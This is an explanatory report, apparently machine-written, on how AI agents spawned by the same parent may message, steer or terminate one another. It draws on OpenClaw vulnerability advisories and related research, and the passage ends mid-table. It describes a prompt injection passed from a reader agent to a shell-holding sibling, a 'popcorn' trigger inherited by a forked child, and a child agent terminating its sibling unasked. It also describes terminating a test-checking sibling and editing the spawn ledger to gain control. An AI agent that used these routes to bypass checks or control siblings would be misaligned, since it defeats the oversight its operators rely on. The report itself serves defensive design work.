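# Authorisation between sibling AI agents created by the same parent agent

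## Agents that create other agents, and what one can do to another

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The program gives the model a task, and the model outputs an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the model outputs an answer. Many agents can now also create, or spawn, other agents while they run. The creator is the parent, the new agent is its child, and two children of the same parent are siblings. Developers use spawning to split up work. For example, one child can read documentation while another writes code, each with its own working memory.

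A parent agent's power over its children is fairly easy to justify because it made them, gave them their tasks and is waiting for the results. Power between siblings is harder to justify. Siblings run at the same time, often on the same files, and one may hold permissions that another lacks. Authorisation between siblings covers the rules on whether one may message, command, interrupt or shut down another, and the code that enforces them.

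### How one agent spawns another

A model only produces text, so it cannot start another agent by itself. The software around it, usually called the harness, gives it a list of tools, one of which creates agents. In OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the guide to a beta feature for developers, the parent's model outputs a call to `spawn_agent` with a task name, a setting for how much of the parent's conversation to copy, and a message containing the task. OpenAI's servers carry out the call and return the new agent's address, such as `/root/agent_a`. The child then runs its own loop, and its final response goes back to the parent as a message.

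What a child agent knows at the start depends on the product. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a child normally begins with a fresh conversation. According to Anthropic, this contains the child's own standing instructions, the task message, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the code repository's state. A child with the messaging tool also gets a list of the other named agents in the session, all of which it can message. The child doesn't receive the parent's conversation unless it is a "fork", which gets all of it. OpenClaw, a widely used open-source personal agent, has the same two modes, and its *Sub-agent tool reference* advises developers to fork sparingly.

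The advice is sound for security as well as cost, because a copied conversation includes any hostile text that has got into it. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) told an OpenClaw agent to read out a file whenever it saw the word "popcorn". They then had it spawn a child whose only job was to tell jokes about history. When they gave the child the word, it read out the file. If every spawn copies the parent's whole memory, an instruction planted in the top agent reaches every agent below it. OpenClaw now starts most children without the parent's conversation, so the result applies mainly to forks, which are still the default for children tied to a chat thread.

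Child agents inherit tools and credentials more freely than conversation. A Claude Code child gets its parent's tools, except for a few that the harness removes, and its definition can restrict them further. OpenAI's newer interface for running agents passes on the tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for linking agents to outside services) and the credentials for those tools. The children also share one filesystem with the parent. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, a child can always fall back on a shared pool of credentials, and full isolation per agent does not exist yet. Siblings therefore tend to start with much the same rights, and a developer who wants them to differ has to remove some deliberately.

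A child that has the spawning tool can create its own children, and repeated spawning makes a tree. The root agent is at the top and answers to the user. OpenAI's addresses show each agent's ancestry. For example, `/root/reviewer/tester` is a child of `/root/reviewer`, which is a sibling of `/root/researcher`. Cai and colleagues write the tree as a set of agents *A* and a set of directed edges *E*, where (*a*, *b*) ∈ *E* means that *a* is the parent of *b*. Every agent except the root has exactly one parent. Two different agents *b* and *c* are siblings if *E* contains both (*a*, *b*) and (*a*, *c*) for some agent *a*.

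Most products limit how many layers deep the tree of agents can go. Claude Code allows three layers below the main conversation by default, and OpenClaw allows five. An agent at the bottom layer, called a leaf agent, doesn't have the spawning tool and so can't create other agents. OpenAI's beta has no fixed depth limit and restricts only how many agents run at once.

Suppose a parent agent has three children. Reader fetches and reads web pages but has no shell, the program through which an agent can run any command on the machine. Builder has a shell and can write to the code repository. Checker runs the tests and reports whether they pass. Reader has no shell because strangers' text comes in through web pages, and the agent that reads it should not be able to run commands.

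### Eight things an agent can do to another

The operations run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Operation | Effect on the target | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See that it exists | None; the actor learns a name and perhaps a status | `list_agents` in OpenAI's beta, which also returns each agent's last task message |
| Read its history | None; the actor learns what the target has read and done | `sessions_history` in OpenClaw |
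| Message it | New information appears in its input | `send_message` in OpenAI's beta, which does not start a new turn |
| Assign it work | It starts on a further task | `followup_task` in OpenAI's beta, for agents other than the root |
| Steer it | It changes course in the middle of a task | `sessions_send` in "steer" mode in OpenClaw |
| Interrupt it | Its current turn stops, but it keeps its context | `interrupt_agent` in OpenAI's beta |
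| Change its settings | It carries on with other permissions, tools or another model | In Claude Code, Anthropic lets no agent's message change a child's permission settings |
| Terminate it | Its run ends | The "cancel" action in OpenClaw, which also stops the target's descendants |

The last four permissions on the list are control rights. Holding one permission does not grant any other. OpenClaw's documentation states that access to an agent's history gives no right to cancel it.

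The names of these operations can mislead, because many of them amount to delivering text. OpenClaw's `sessions_send` has modes that leave a note for the target's next turn, start or queue a turn, or inject guidance into a turn already under way. The same text could be sent in any of these modes, and its effect depends on how the harness handles it and how the receiving model interprets it. In Claude Code, a message to a child that has already finished sets it running again. A sibling with the messaging tool can send that message, and in an interactive session the revived agent then reports to that sibling instead of to the main conversation. Permission to message is therefore, in effect, permission to assign work and collect the result.

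Termination comes last because the target can do nothing after it, but steering can do more damage. If Reader terminates Builder, Builder's unfinished work is lost, whereas if Reader steers Builder, Builder still has its shell and write access and uses them as Reader directs. Anthropic says that a child acts on its launcher's directions "within its own permission settings", but those settings limit the agent that receives the order, and the sender's own limits may be much tighter.

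*P*(*a*) is the set of permissions that agent *a* holds directly. If *a* can steer *b*, and *b* obeys, then *a* can bring about anything in *P*(*a*) ∪ *P*(*b*). If *b* can steer *c* in the same way, the union also includes *P*(*c*). If all three siblings can steer one another, each can bring about anything that any of them can do, so withholding the shell from Reader serves no purpose. A right to terminate does not compound in this way, because terminating an agent does not give access to its permissions.

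Termination is also easier to notice than steering, because a steered agent still appears to be working. In another of their tests, Cai and colleagues had an OpenClaw agent spawn one child to report the price of Bitcoin every half hour and a second to update the price every ten seconds for an hour. They told the first child, in ordinary language, to terminate the second. It found its sibling and terminated it without the parent's approval. They expected an owner to spot this sort of attack, because an agent that should be working has stopped.

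The ranking reverses when the target is itself a safeguard, so an attacker would want to steer Builder but terminate Checker. With Checker gone, nothing tests what Builder writes, and Cai and colleagues point out that a compromised agent might even take over the job of the sibling it has terminated.

### Who may do what to whom

An access matrix sets all this out in a table. Each row is an agent that acts, each column an agent that it acts upon, and each cell holds the operations that the first may perform on the second. Suppose that the parent may do anything to its children and that each child may report back:

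| | Parent | Reader | Builder | Checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Parent** | – | all eight | all eight | all eight |
| **Reader** | message | – | ? | ? |
| **Builder** | message | ? | – | ? |
| **Checker** | message | ? | ? | – |

This report is about the cells with question marks, which represent what one sibling can do to another. There are six of them but only three parent-child pairs, because direction matters between siblings. For example, Checker telling Builder that a test failed is different from Builder telling Checker to pass it. In general, *n* siblings make *n* parent-child pairs and *n*(*n* − 1) ordered sibling pairs. OpenClaw limits an agent to five children by default, which makes 5 parent-child pairs and 20 ordered sibling pairs. Claude Code lets 20 subagents run at once by default, and if all of them had the same parent, there would be 380 ordered sibling pairs.

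Each cell holds eight yes-or-no decisions, so even the small table leaves 48 decisions to make. Nobody will make them by hand for agents that may run for only a few minutes, so a system needs a rule that fills in the cells as agents appear. Current products differ even on whether to allow plain messages. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* says children get no messaging tools by default, while Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* says any teammate can message any other by name.

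A rule also needs an enforcement point, which is code outside the model that permits or refuses each operation. An instruction telling Reader to leave Builder alone is not an enforcement point, because input may persuade the model to ignore it.

### How Reader can borrow Builder's shell

Prompt injection is the usual way to make a model abandon its instructions. An attacker puts text where an agent will read it, such as on a web page, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction. This can happen because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and does not always tell them apart. Anthropic warns that a child agent may have read pages and files that the user never reviewed, and that these can contain instructions aimed at the main conversation. Claude Code therefore scans each child's final report and flags passages that imitate its own system messages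 or mention certain permission settings. The scan does not judge whether a passage is malicious, and Anthropic says it is no substitute for restricting what the child can access.

How the harness checks requests determines what an injected Reader can reach. A program has ambient authority when it can act on something just by naming it and the operation, because the system checks only who or where the program is. For example, when an ordinary program opens a file, it gives a filename, and the operating system checks the rights of the user who started the program. A harness works the same way if it accepts "steer Builder" from any agent in the session. Reader then needs only Builder's name, which is freely available from rosters and listing tools. The main alternative is the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a thing and permits stated operations on it.

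Builder's part resembles that of a confused deputy, a program that a caller with fewer rights gets to misuse its own. The term comes from a story that Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, called nearly true. Customers of Tymshare, a timesharing company, could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in a system directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file as the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

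In the sibling case, Reader corresponds to the customer and Builder to the compiler. Reader reads on a web page that the project needs a certain command run, and passes this on to Builder as an instruction. The harness allows it because both agents belong to the same session, and Builder runs the command in its shell. Builder used only permissions the parent meant it to have, and nobody broke into it.

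The attack uses only the cell in Reader's row under Builder's name, so leaving that cell empty blocks it. But if Reader then finds that a library Builder is using has changed, it can only tell Builder through the parent, which may be busy or may have crashed. Two questions remain open. The first is which of the six cells between Reader, Builder and Checker should be filled, and with which operations. The second is whether the people who write the harness should fill them, or the parent when it spawns the three agents, or the siblings themselves by handing rights to one another.

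## Control that follows descent: parents over children, none between siblings

Under the simplest rule, none of the six cells contains a control right. An agent may steer, interrupt, terminate or reconfigure only the agents below it in the tree. Reader, Builder and Checker are siblings, so none of them can control another. The harness developers write this rule into the code once, so neither the parent nor the siblings have to fill in the cells. With 20 siblings, the same rule covers all 380 ordered pairs.

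A harness can apply the rule to control rights and still let siblings send each other plain messages, or it can also restrict messages to those between parents and children.

### From time-sharing to the access matrix

The rule is much older than language models. In the 1960s, time-sharing computers began to run many people's programs at once, and their designers had to stop one program from damaging another. By 1966, researchers at MIT had a design in which a running program could create an "inferior" environment with its own list of rights and start other programs inside it. The creator could pass down most kinds of rights it held, in full or in narrower form. It could also take rights back, stop everything in the inferior environment, and inspect or alter what it had stopped.

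The main use was debugging, where a programmer's tools must run a faulty program without letting it damage the programmer's files. If the faulty program crashed, the system suspended it and alerted the creator, on the grounds that only the creator would know what the crash meant. A creator could pass down rights to files, devices and certain procedures, but not its control over another inferior environment. Two environments with the same creator therefore had no direct way to control each other.

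Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, showed why control rights are needed by describing an imaginary system without them. Its processes (running programs) share nothing and can only send each other messages, which the receiver may ignore. No process can damage another, but nobody can stop one that has gone wrong, and it can waste the machine's resources indefinitely. An agent system with only messages would have the same defect, and a runaway agent would also keep costing money.

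Lampson noted that a simple tree can supply the missing control, then proposed the more general access matrix. Each row is a domain, an environment with its own set of rights, and the columns are objects, which include domains as well as files. "Control" over a domain lets the holder remove rights from that domain's row. "Owner" access to an object lets the holder add rights to that object in any row. In Lampson's example, domain 1 has both over domain 2, much as a parent would over a child. But the matrix doesn't tie these rights to ancestry, so the descent rule is just one restrictive way to fill it in. Domain 1's owner right carries a flag that allows copying, so domain 1 could give an unrelated domain 3 the same rights over domain 2.

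Lampson also noted that a domain can't stop its subordinate from accepting rights that a third domain offers. His example was cheating on a test. If Builder holds a copyable right to the shell, it could give that right to its sibling Reader without asking their parent, even though neither sibling controls the other. Lampson's remedy was a further right, "augment", which the giver would need to hold over the receiver. If only an agent's ancestors hold that right, Builder can't give Reader any rights.

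A year later, Graham and Denning (1972) set out eight rules for such a matrix in *Protection: principles and practice*. The rules cover creating and deleting subjects (the active parties, such as processes) and granting and removing rights. Each subject has a controller, another subject with special rights over it, which is close to having one parent per agent.

### The rule as a formula

Cai and colleagues apply the idea to language-model agents. They assume one parent per agent because a session normally stays within one conversation window. They write κ(*a*) for the set of operations that agent *a* may perform, such as `spawn`, `kill` and `delegate`, which here means assigning a task to a child. Their default rule for termination is:

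Terminate(*a*, *b*) ⇒ `kill` ∈ κ(*a*) ∧ ((*a*, *b*) ∈ *E* ∨ *a* = *a*₀)

In words, *a* may terminate *b* only if *a* holds the `kill` permission and is either the direct parent of *b* or the root agent, *a*₀. An explicit authorisation for a particular agent can override this default. The same formula also serves as an invariant called termination scope, a condition that a correct system must never break.

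If each agent has only one parent, siblings can't be each other's ancestors, so control that follows descent gives neither sibling control over the other. Let *b* and *c* be different children of *a*. If *b* were also a parent of *c*, then *c* would have two parents. *b* also can't be a more distant ancestor of *c*, because any path down to *c* goes through *a*, and *b* can't be above *a* when it is *a*'s child. A harness that let an agent acquire a second parent would lose this guarantee.

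The implication in the formula runs only one way, so it limits who may terminate an agent without guaranteeing that anyone can. A harness that refused every termination request would satisfy the invariant, but its users would be unable to stop a runaway process like the one Lampson described. Parents therefore need a separate guarantee that their own stop orders work.

The formula also doesn't match the sentence that explains it. The formula names the direct parent and the root, whereas the sentence gives them power over "any of their descendants". These agree in a tree with two layers below the root, because the root can terminate everyone and each agent in the first layer is the direct parent of everything beneath it. They differ once there is a third layer, which Claude Code allows by default.

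Suppose the parent of our three siblings is a child of the root, and Builder spawns a child called Linter to check the style of its code.

| Caller | Target | Direct parent or root | Any ancestor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Root | Linter | permit | permit |
| Parent | Builder | permit | permit |
| Parent | Linter | **refuse** | **permit** |
| Builder | Linter | permit | permit |
| Reader | Builder | refuse | refuse |
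| Reader | Linter | refuse | refuse |
| Linter | Builder | refuse | refuse |

The readings differ only on whether Parent may terminate its grandchild, and neither gives an agent any power over its siblings. If Builder crashes and Linter keeps running, the formula would require Parent to ask the root to stop Linter, while the wider reading would let Parent stop it directly. The narrower reading has no obvious benefit, since Parent already has full power over Builder, which has full power over Linter.

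The wider reading is also easier to extend. Cai and colleagues write *a* ≺ *b* when *b* is a descendant of *a*. Under the wider reading, *a* may exercise a control right *r* over *b* only if *r* ∈ κ(*a*) and *a* ≺ *b*. Their invariant covers only termination, so a system could satisfy it and still let Reader steer Builder, which is more dangerous than letting Reader terminate Builder.

### How a harness checks a request

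An agent's request to control another reaches the harness as a tool call. The check takes four steps:

1. **Identify the caller.** The harness runs every agent's loop, so it knows which loop produced the call. It relies on that and ignores any name that the model wrote in the call.
2. **Find the target.** The harness turns the target's name into an identifier that belongs to one agent only.
3. **Look up the permission.** The caller must hold the right to this kind of operation.
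4. **Walk up the tree.** The harness starts at the target's parent and moves up one parent at a time. If it meets the caller, it permits the operation. If it passes the root without meeting the caller, it refuses.

When Parent asks to stop Linter, the walk goes from Builder to Parent, and the request is allowed. When Reader asks to steer Builder, the walk goes from Parent to the root, and the request is refused. The walk takes at most as many steps as the tree has layers, so the default limits allow at most three lookups in Claude Code and five in OpenClaw.

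The other three steps depend on the first identifying the sender correctly. Lampson illustrated this step with a process numbered 6389 that sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9. The receiver gets 6389, 31, 45, 9, because the system puts the sender's number in front and the sender can't change it. Learning the number doesn't help anyone impersonate process 6389, because it isn't a password. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime from Amazon that works the same way. Its tool for sending mail has no "from" field for the model to fill in, and the host machine adds the sender to each message. If Reader's model could fill in that field, a hostile web page could get it to write "Parent", and the harness would then carry out the other three steps correctly but with the wrong sender.

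The second step can fail if the system reuses names. Suppose Builder finishes and Parent spawns a new agent, also called Builder. A delayed order to terminate the old Builder could then terminate the new one. Lampson's system avoids this by permanently assigning each number to one process.

Some harnesses could skip the walk and compare addresses, because an address such as `/root/reviewer/tester` already lists the agent's ancestors. The comparison has to go name by name, because comparing the raw text would make `/root/review` look like the parent of its sibling `/root/reviewer`, whose address starts with the same characters.

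The record of which agent spawned which also needs protection. In L3M, the harness keeps this record in a ledger that ordinary agents can't reach. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge, however, that an agent with an unsandboxed shell, meaning one that can run commands anywhere on the machine, could edit the ledger, and that the only safeguard is a review of the command. Builder has a shell, so if the record is in a file Builder can write to, Builder can make itself any agent's parent.

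### The Agent Capability Registry

Cai and colleagues propose to enforce their rule with an Agent Capability Registry, which is a table of permissions rather than a set of capabilities in the sense of unforgeable references. When an agent spawns a child, the parent registers one list of the tools and outside services that the child's role requires and another of operations on agents, such as `spawn` and `kill`. A parent can't register a permission that it doesn't hold. An enforcement point then intercepts each of the child's calls and checks it against the lists.

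Cai and colleagues let nobody change the lists after registration, so that an attacker has no editing interface to abuse and a child's permissions can't drift while it runs. But they also make `kill` specific to its target. The registry accepts `kill(c)` in agent *b*'s list only if *b* is already the parent of *c*.

Taken literally, these two requirements mean that no agent below the root can ever terminate its children:

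- Parent spawns Builder and registers its permissions. Builder has no children yet, so the registry can't accept `kill` for any target.
- Builder spawns Linter, and the tree gains an edge from Builder to Linter.
- Builder asks to terminate Linter. `kill(Linter)` isn't in Builder's list, and nobody may add it, so the registry refuses.

Parent couldn't have registered `kill(Linter)` in advance, because Linter didn't exist yet and the formula gives Parent no right to terminate Linter that it could pass on.

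This needs only a small change to the registry, which should store `kill` without a target and check the current tree when a call arrives. Cai and colleagues seem to intend something like this, because elsewhere they describe checking operations against the list "together with any edge-based constraints". Builder's permitted kinds of operation then stay fixed, but it can perform them on more agents as it spawns them. This doesn't bring back the editing interface that Cai and colleagues wanted to avoid, because an agent can add targets only by spawning them.

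The repair weakens what they prove about the registry. Under their soundness theorem, an agent performs only the operations in its list. The theorem therefore restricts the target if the list contains `kill(Linter)`, but if it contains plain `kill`, only the tree check determines which agents Builder may terminate. That check needs its own proof, or at least its own tests.

Fixed lists also rule out revocation. If Parent comes to suspect Builder, it can't revoke Builder's right to spawn while letting it finish its work, so it can only terminate Builder. L3M lets grants change after the spawn, but this makes its guarantee more complicated. A later grant must stay within its issuer's permissions, but the issuer may be the grandparent, so the grant can exceed what the agent's own parent holds.

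Cai and colleagues describe two ways the registry could handle a sibling's termination request. In one passage, it denies the request outright. In another, about how it would have stopped one Bitcoin agent from terminating the other, the enforcement point suspends the request and forwards it to the shared parent for approval. Forwarding seems better when the sibling might be right. If Checker sees Builder deleting the test data, a bare refusal discards a useful warning. But forwarding also lets a compromised agent keep sending the parent plausible requests until one is approved. The registry is still a proposal, and Cai and colleagues reason through how it would block their attacks without reporting measurements of a working version.

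### Stopping a whole subtree

If Parent terminates Builder, Linter is usually terminated too. This is a cascading stop, in which terminating an agent also terminates its descendants. OpenClaw's "cancel" does this, and so does L3M, which retires the deepest agents first.

The order matters if the harness fails halfway. If it stopped Builder first and then crashed, Linter would still be running with no parent. Stopping children before their parents leaves every surviving agent with a running parent, and the harness can resume later where it left off. The order also helps L3M track its budget of model calls. Each parent lends its children part of its own budget, and when a child is retired, its share goes back to the parent, which still exists because it is retired later.

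Stopping agents from the bottom up also has a weakness. Builder is still running while the harness stops Linter, so Builder might spawn a replacement. A careful harness would therefore first refuse new spawns anywhere in the subtree, then stop the agents from the deepest layer up, and only then report to Parent that the work has ended.

Cascading stops also affect how the two readings of the termination rule compare. When Parent's order to stop Builder reaches Linter, Parent has in effect terminated a grandchild, which the formula forbids. Counting Linter's termination as Builder's act would satisfy the formula, but that is awkward if Parent is stopping Builder because Builder has crashed. The wider reading doesn't need this workaround. If stops cascade, the practical difference between the readings is whether Parent can remove Linter and keep Builder.

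Without a cascade, Linter becomes an orphan. It keeps spending money and holding credentials, and may keep writing to the repository, although no agent is waiting for its result. Lampson described his runaway process as wasting resources but doing no damage. An orphaned agent could do damage because it still has permissions. This fault follows from the design, but no incident seems to have been documented yet. The formal model of Cai and colleagues adds an agent and an edge at each spawn but has no step for when an agent ends, so it leaves open what happens to that agent's children.

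The check can also fail for an orphan, an agent whose parent has ended. If the harness deletes Builder's entry when Builder ends, the walk up from Linter stops at the missing entry, and Parent can no longer prove its authority over Linter. Keeping the entries of ended agents prevents this. L3M's ledger is append-only, so it still records the line of descent after the agents end.

Two other designs deal with orphans. In the first, the harness hands them to their nearest living ancestor, much as Unix systems give an orphaned process to a system process. This is safe for siblings as long as the new parent is an ancestor. If Reader adopted Linter just because Reader was free, it would gain control over an agent it didn't create. The second design prevents orphans from arising. L3M has a restricted form of the right to spawn, called "drive", under which every child retires when the call that started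 it returns. This makes such children unsuitable for long-running tasks.

### What the rule gains and costs

I think the best argument for the rule is that an agent gains no new permissions by steering its descendants if rights are passed on only in equal or narrower form, which is called attenuation. If every child's permissions lie within its parent's, then *P*(*b*) ⊆ *P*(*a*) whenever *a* is an ancestor of *b*, so *P*(*a*) ∪ *P*(*b*) is just *P*(*a*). Siblings have no such relation, which is why Reader gains a shell by steering Builder.

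L3M comes close to this in practice. Its harness refuses any spawn request for more rights than the parent holds, and Eisenach and colleagues prove a bound on rights across the whole tree. The bound is a little looser than the spawn rule alone would give, because each child also receives rights over its parent's own branches of the repository, which the parent's recorded grant doesn't list. The bound also doesn't apply where a human grants extra rights.

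The parent is also usually best placed to judge whether stopping a child would help, because it knows why it made each child and what it is waiting for. If an agent is hijacked, the damage it can do through its control rights is limited to its own subtree, so a hijacked leaf agent controls no other agents.

But under attenuation, Parent must hold a shell to give Builder one, and Parent also reads what Reader sends back. A hostile web page can therefore still reach the shell indirectly, if Reader repeats the page's instruction in its report and Parent accepts it and steers Builder accordingly. Parent is then the confused deputy, even though the descent rule permits every step.

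Claude Code's scan of child reports addresses this route, and L3M can narrow it much further. In L3M, a fixed program can give the web page to a fresh agent that has no access to the network or the project, ask it a single question, and accept only "yes", "no" or "unclear", treating any other reply as "unclear". Each call then lets through at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence from the page, provided that timing and failures carry no further information. The answer may still be wrong. The method also suits only questions with a short list of possible answers, so it can't replace Reader when the job is to explain how a library works.

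The more familiar objection is that all coordination has to pass through the parent. This applies fully when messages, like control, follow the tree. They do by default in L3M, where an agent may write to its ancestors and its own subtree but needs a specific grant to write to a sibling. Parent's model then reads each message from Reader and writes another to Builder. If each of 20 siblings sends one message to each of the others, 380 messages go through Parent's working memory. An urgent request to stop Builder waits in the same queue, and if Parent hangs, the request waits indefinitely.

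Some of this overhead is avoidable. In L3M an agent can have a hook, a small program that determines what happens to each incoming event. A parent's hook can forward a message or retire a child without calling the model, even while the parent is busy with a slow tool. This makes the parent a much faster relay, but it can also defeat the rule against control between siblings. If Parent's hook retires Builder whenever Checker asks, Checker can in effect terminate Builder. The tree check won't detect this, because the order does come from Builder's parent.

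A developer also has to consider which agent spawns which. Builder, an agent with a coding task, might naturally spawn Checker to test its code. The descent rule would then let Builder terminate Checker or steer it into passing everything. If Parent spawns both agents instead, neither can terminate or steer the other, so Checker is protected from Builder but cannot stop it.

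## The OpenClaw flaw that let siblings control each other

Until March 2026, a flaw in OpenClaw broke the descent rule by letting a leaf agent steer or terminate its siblings. OpenClaw checked the leaf's requests as if the parent had made them. The main public account is OSV's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026), a 13 March advisory in a database of open-source vulnerabilities. The flaw affected every OpenClaw release up to 2026.3.8, and version 2026.3.11 fixed it.

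The advisory rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10, or "high", under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard formula for severity. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-32915 Detail* (2026) shows a score of 9.3, or "critical", for the same flaw under version 4.0. VulnCheck, a security company, supplied that score, and the government agency that runs the database has not given one of its own.

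The two scores come from different formulas, so the higher one doesn't mean that anyone later judged the flaw to be worse. Their inputs are largely the same. An attacker needs local access but few privileges, the attack is easy, and no user has to do anything. The scores measure how much harm the flaw could do, and neither database has a report of anyone exploiting it.

### How a view of siblings became control over them

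OpenClaw agents manage their children through a tool called `subagents`, which at the time could list, steer and terminate them. OpenClaw's *fix(security): restrict leaf subagent control scope*, the code change that fixed the flaw, shows how it arose. Before acting on a call, the harness determined whose children it applied to. If the caller could spawn agents, the harness used the caller's own children. If the caller was a leaf, it had no children, so the harness used its parent's children instead. According to a comment in the old code, this was to let the leaf see its siblings' runs.

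Steering and terminating used the same lookup, so a leaf that got its parent's view could also steer and terminate the agents its parent controlled. The harness refused a request only when the caller targeted itself.

As a result, leaf agents, the least trusted, could control all their siblings, while a child that could spawn had no control over its siblings. Children couldn't spawn by default at that time, so every child was a leaf unless a developer had changed the setting. One of the project's automated tests confirmed that leaf agents had the tool, with the note "for visibility".

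Suppose Parent is the main agent, and Reader, Builder and Checker are its leaf children. A web page has injected Reader, whose model now asks to steer Builder. An affected version of OpenClaw would handle the request like this:

1. The harness correctly identifies the caller as Reader.
2. Reader is a leaf, so the harness looks up its parent and carries on with Parent's scope.
3. The harness searches the runs that Parent started and finds Builder.
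4. Builder is not the caller, so the harness delivers the instruction.
5. Builder follows it, using its own shell.

The harness identified the caller correctly and had an accurate record of the tree, but it replaced Reader with Parent before checking the request. Parent is allowed to steer Builder, so the request went through. VulnCheck classed the flaw as incorrect authorisation, which fits because OpenClaw did run a check, but on the wrong agent.

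The flaw also defeated sandboxing. A sandbox limits the files, programs and network addresses that an agent can reach, and a developer might well put Reader in one and leave Builder outside. Without breaking out of its sandbox, Reader could send a request to the harness, which runs outside it, and have Builder do what Reader could not. The test that OpenClaw added with the fix pairs a sandboxed leaf with an unsandboxed sibling.

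### What the fix changed

The fix has three parts:

- Leaf agents no longer get the `subagents` tool by default.
- A child's control covers only its own descendants, and no longer its parent's.
- The harness rejects any request to steer or terminate a run outside that scope.

For the three siblings, the results are as follows.

| Request | Up to 2026.3.8 | From 2026.3.11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reader lists runs | Reader, Builder and Checker | No tool; an empty list if a developer restores the tool |
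| Reader steers or terminates Builder | permit | **refuse** |
| Reader steers or terminates itself | refuse | refuse |
| Parent steers or terminates Builder | permit | permit |

These protections overlap, so a later bug in one of them won't necessarily let siblings control each other again. If a developer gives the tool back to Reader, the harness still searches only Reader's children and shouldn't find Builder. If some other lookup does find Builder, the harness checks whether the caller requested Builder's run, and refuses because Parent requested it, not Reader.

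The fix also stopped siblings from viewing each other's status, the harmless feature that had led to the flaw. Checker can no longer see whether Builder is still running, which might be useful to know before starting the tests. OpenClaw could have kept the shared list for viewing and used the caller's own scope for control. Removing the tool was the safer quick repair, but now even a simple status question has to go through Parent.

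The new check is narrower than the advisory's term "descendant tree" suggests. The code lets a child control a run only if that child requested it, which covers direct children but not grandchildren. The termination rule of Cai and colleagues has the same mismatch, which doesn't affect control between siblings in either case.

OpenClaw soon strengthened the fix in *fix: harden subagent control boundaries*. People can also control children by typing chat commands, so the developers made the tool and the commands use the same ownership check. They also began storing each child's role when it spawns, along with a control scope of either "children" or "none". Until then, the harness had inferred the role from the child's depth in the tree, which a restored session's name might not show. A leaf has the scope "none", so it can't control another session even if the records list it as that session's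 owner.

### Routes that the check did not cover

A shared check protects only the requests that pass through it. OpenClaw had other routes between siblings, and several had flaws of their own.

One was `session_status`, a tool that reports on a session and can change which model it uses. According to GitLab's *GHSA-hh43-q692-2xmq* (2026), a duplicate entry for an existing advisory, a sandboxed child could use it to read or change the state of its parent or a sibling. The flaw scored 8.4 under CVSS version 3.1, and OpenClaw 2026.3.11 fixed it too. Changing another agent's settings is a control right, and its use can be hard to notice. If Reader could switch Checker to a weaker model, Checker would still report test results but might miss more errors.

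The command for sending a follow-up message to a child also had a flaw. Until version 2026.3.22, a leaf could use it to message sessions outside its authority, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-35662* (2026). OpenClaw's *Subagents: restrict follow-up messaging scope* shows that the old code worked out the caller's authority for steering requests but not for plain messages. The fix applied the same ownership check to both.

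Programs could also end a session through a web address on OpenClaw's server. OSV's *CVE-2026-34512* (2026) reports that until version 2026.3.25, the server accepted these requests from anyone with a valid login token, without checking who owned the session. After that fix, some callers with read-only permission could still end runs until version 2026.4.2, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41298* (2026).

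Other flaws concerned the restrictions a new child inherits. OpenClaw can run an outside coding agent as a child through the Agent Client Protocol (ACP). OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026) reports that such children did not inherit the limits on depth, number of children, control scope or permitted targets. OpenClaw 2026.4.22 fixed this flaw, which scores only 2.3 under CVSS 4.0. GitLab's *GHSA-p7gr-f84w-hqg5* (2026), an advisory from early March, describes a sandboxed session that could spawn a child with no sandbox.

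Inheritance flaws undermine the descent rule even when the ownership check works. The rule lets an agent steer its descendants on the assumption that they can't do more than it can. If a sandboxed Reader can spawn an unsandboxed child, it can get around its sandbox by steering that child instead of Builder. The harness will allow this because it correctly identifies Reader as the child's parent.

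### Two agents tracking Bitcoin

In the Bitcoin test by Cai and colleagues, one child agent terminated its sibling on request, without the parent's approval. The researchers ran OpenClaw in a container with mostly default settings, enabled command-line access, and talked to the agents through a Discord server. BTC Reporter, the child that reported prices, had a persistent session in which a person could keep giving it instructions. Its sibling, BTC Tracker, had a single task, which the researchers made long enough that Tracker would still be running when they gave the order to terminate it.

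They then tried all their attacks on five more models: MiniMax M2.5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. All five showed the same main behaviours. Cai and colleagues conclude that the weakness is in the framework and that swapping the model doesn't meaningfully help.

Changing the model is not a dependable defence, since none of the models tested prevented the attack. But Cai and colleagues report neither the number of trials nor a success rate, so their results show that termination can happen, but not how often. A model that refused nine times out of ten might still be listed as susceptible.

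The flaw did not appear in Agent Zero or Hermes, two other open-source agent frameworks. Their child agents only complete a task and return the result, so there is no lasting child session in which to give the order. Cai and colleagues attribute this to missing features, not access control. If either framework added lasting sessions and a way to terminate running agents, its developers would also need to add an access check.

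The test also leaves open whose authority Reporter was using. Under the termination rule, Reporter had no right to stop Tracker. But the order came from the people running the system, who were surely entitled to stop any of their agents and may reasonably expect such an order to work. The dangerous case is an order from a stranger, hidden in a web page or in a conversation that the child inherited. Cai and colleagues argue that such an order would have the same effect, but their termination test used a direct instruction.

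A harness needs to separate these cases, so it must record more than which agent made the request. OpenClaw's *Session tools* now distinguishes between the author of a message, the person whose authority a turn runs under, and the agent that started the action.

### Which route was still open?

Cai and colleagues say they used "OpenClaw Version 3.13", presumably 2026.3.13, which came out after the sibling flaw was fixed. OSV's *CVE-2026-32915* (2026) lists affected versions only up to a test release of 2026.3.11. If that version number is right, Reporter did not use the flaw from the March advisory. Under the default depth limit, Reporter would not have had the `subagents` tool either.

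Several other routes were open in that version:

| Possible route | State in 2026.3.13 | How it could have stopped Tracker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The `subagents` tool | Closed since 2026.3.11 | It could not, unless the version number is wrong |
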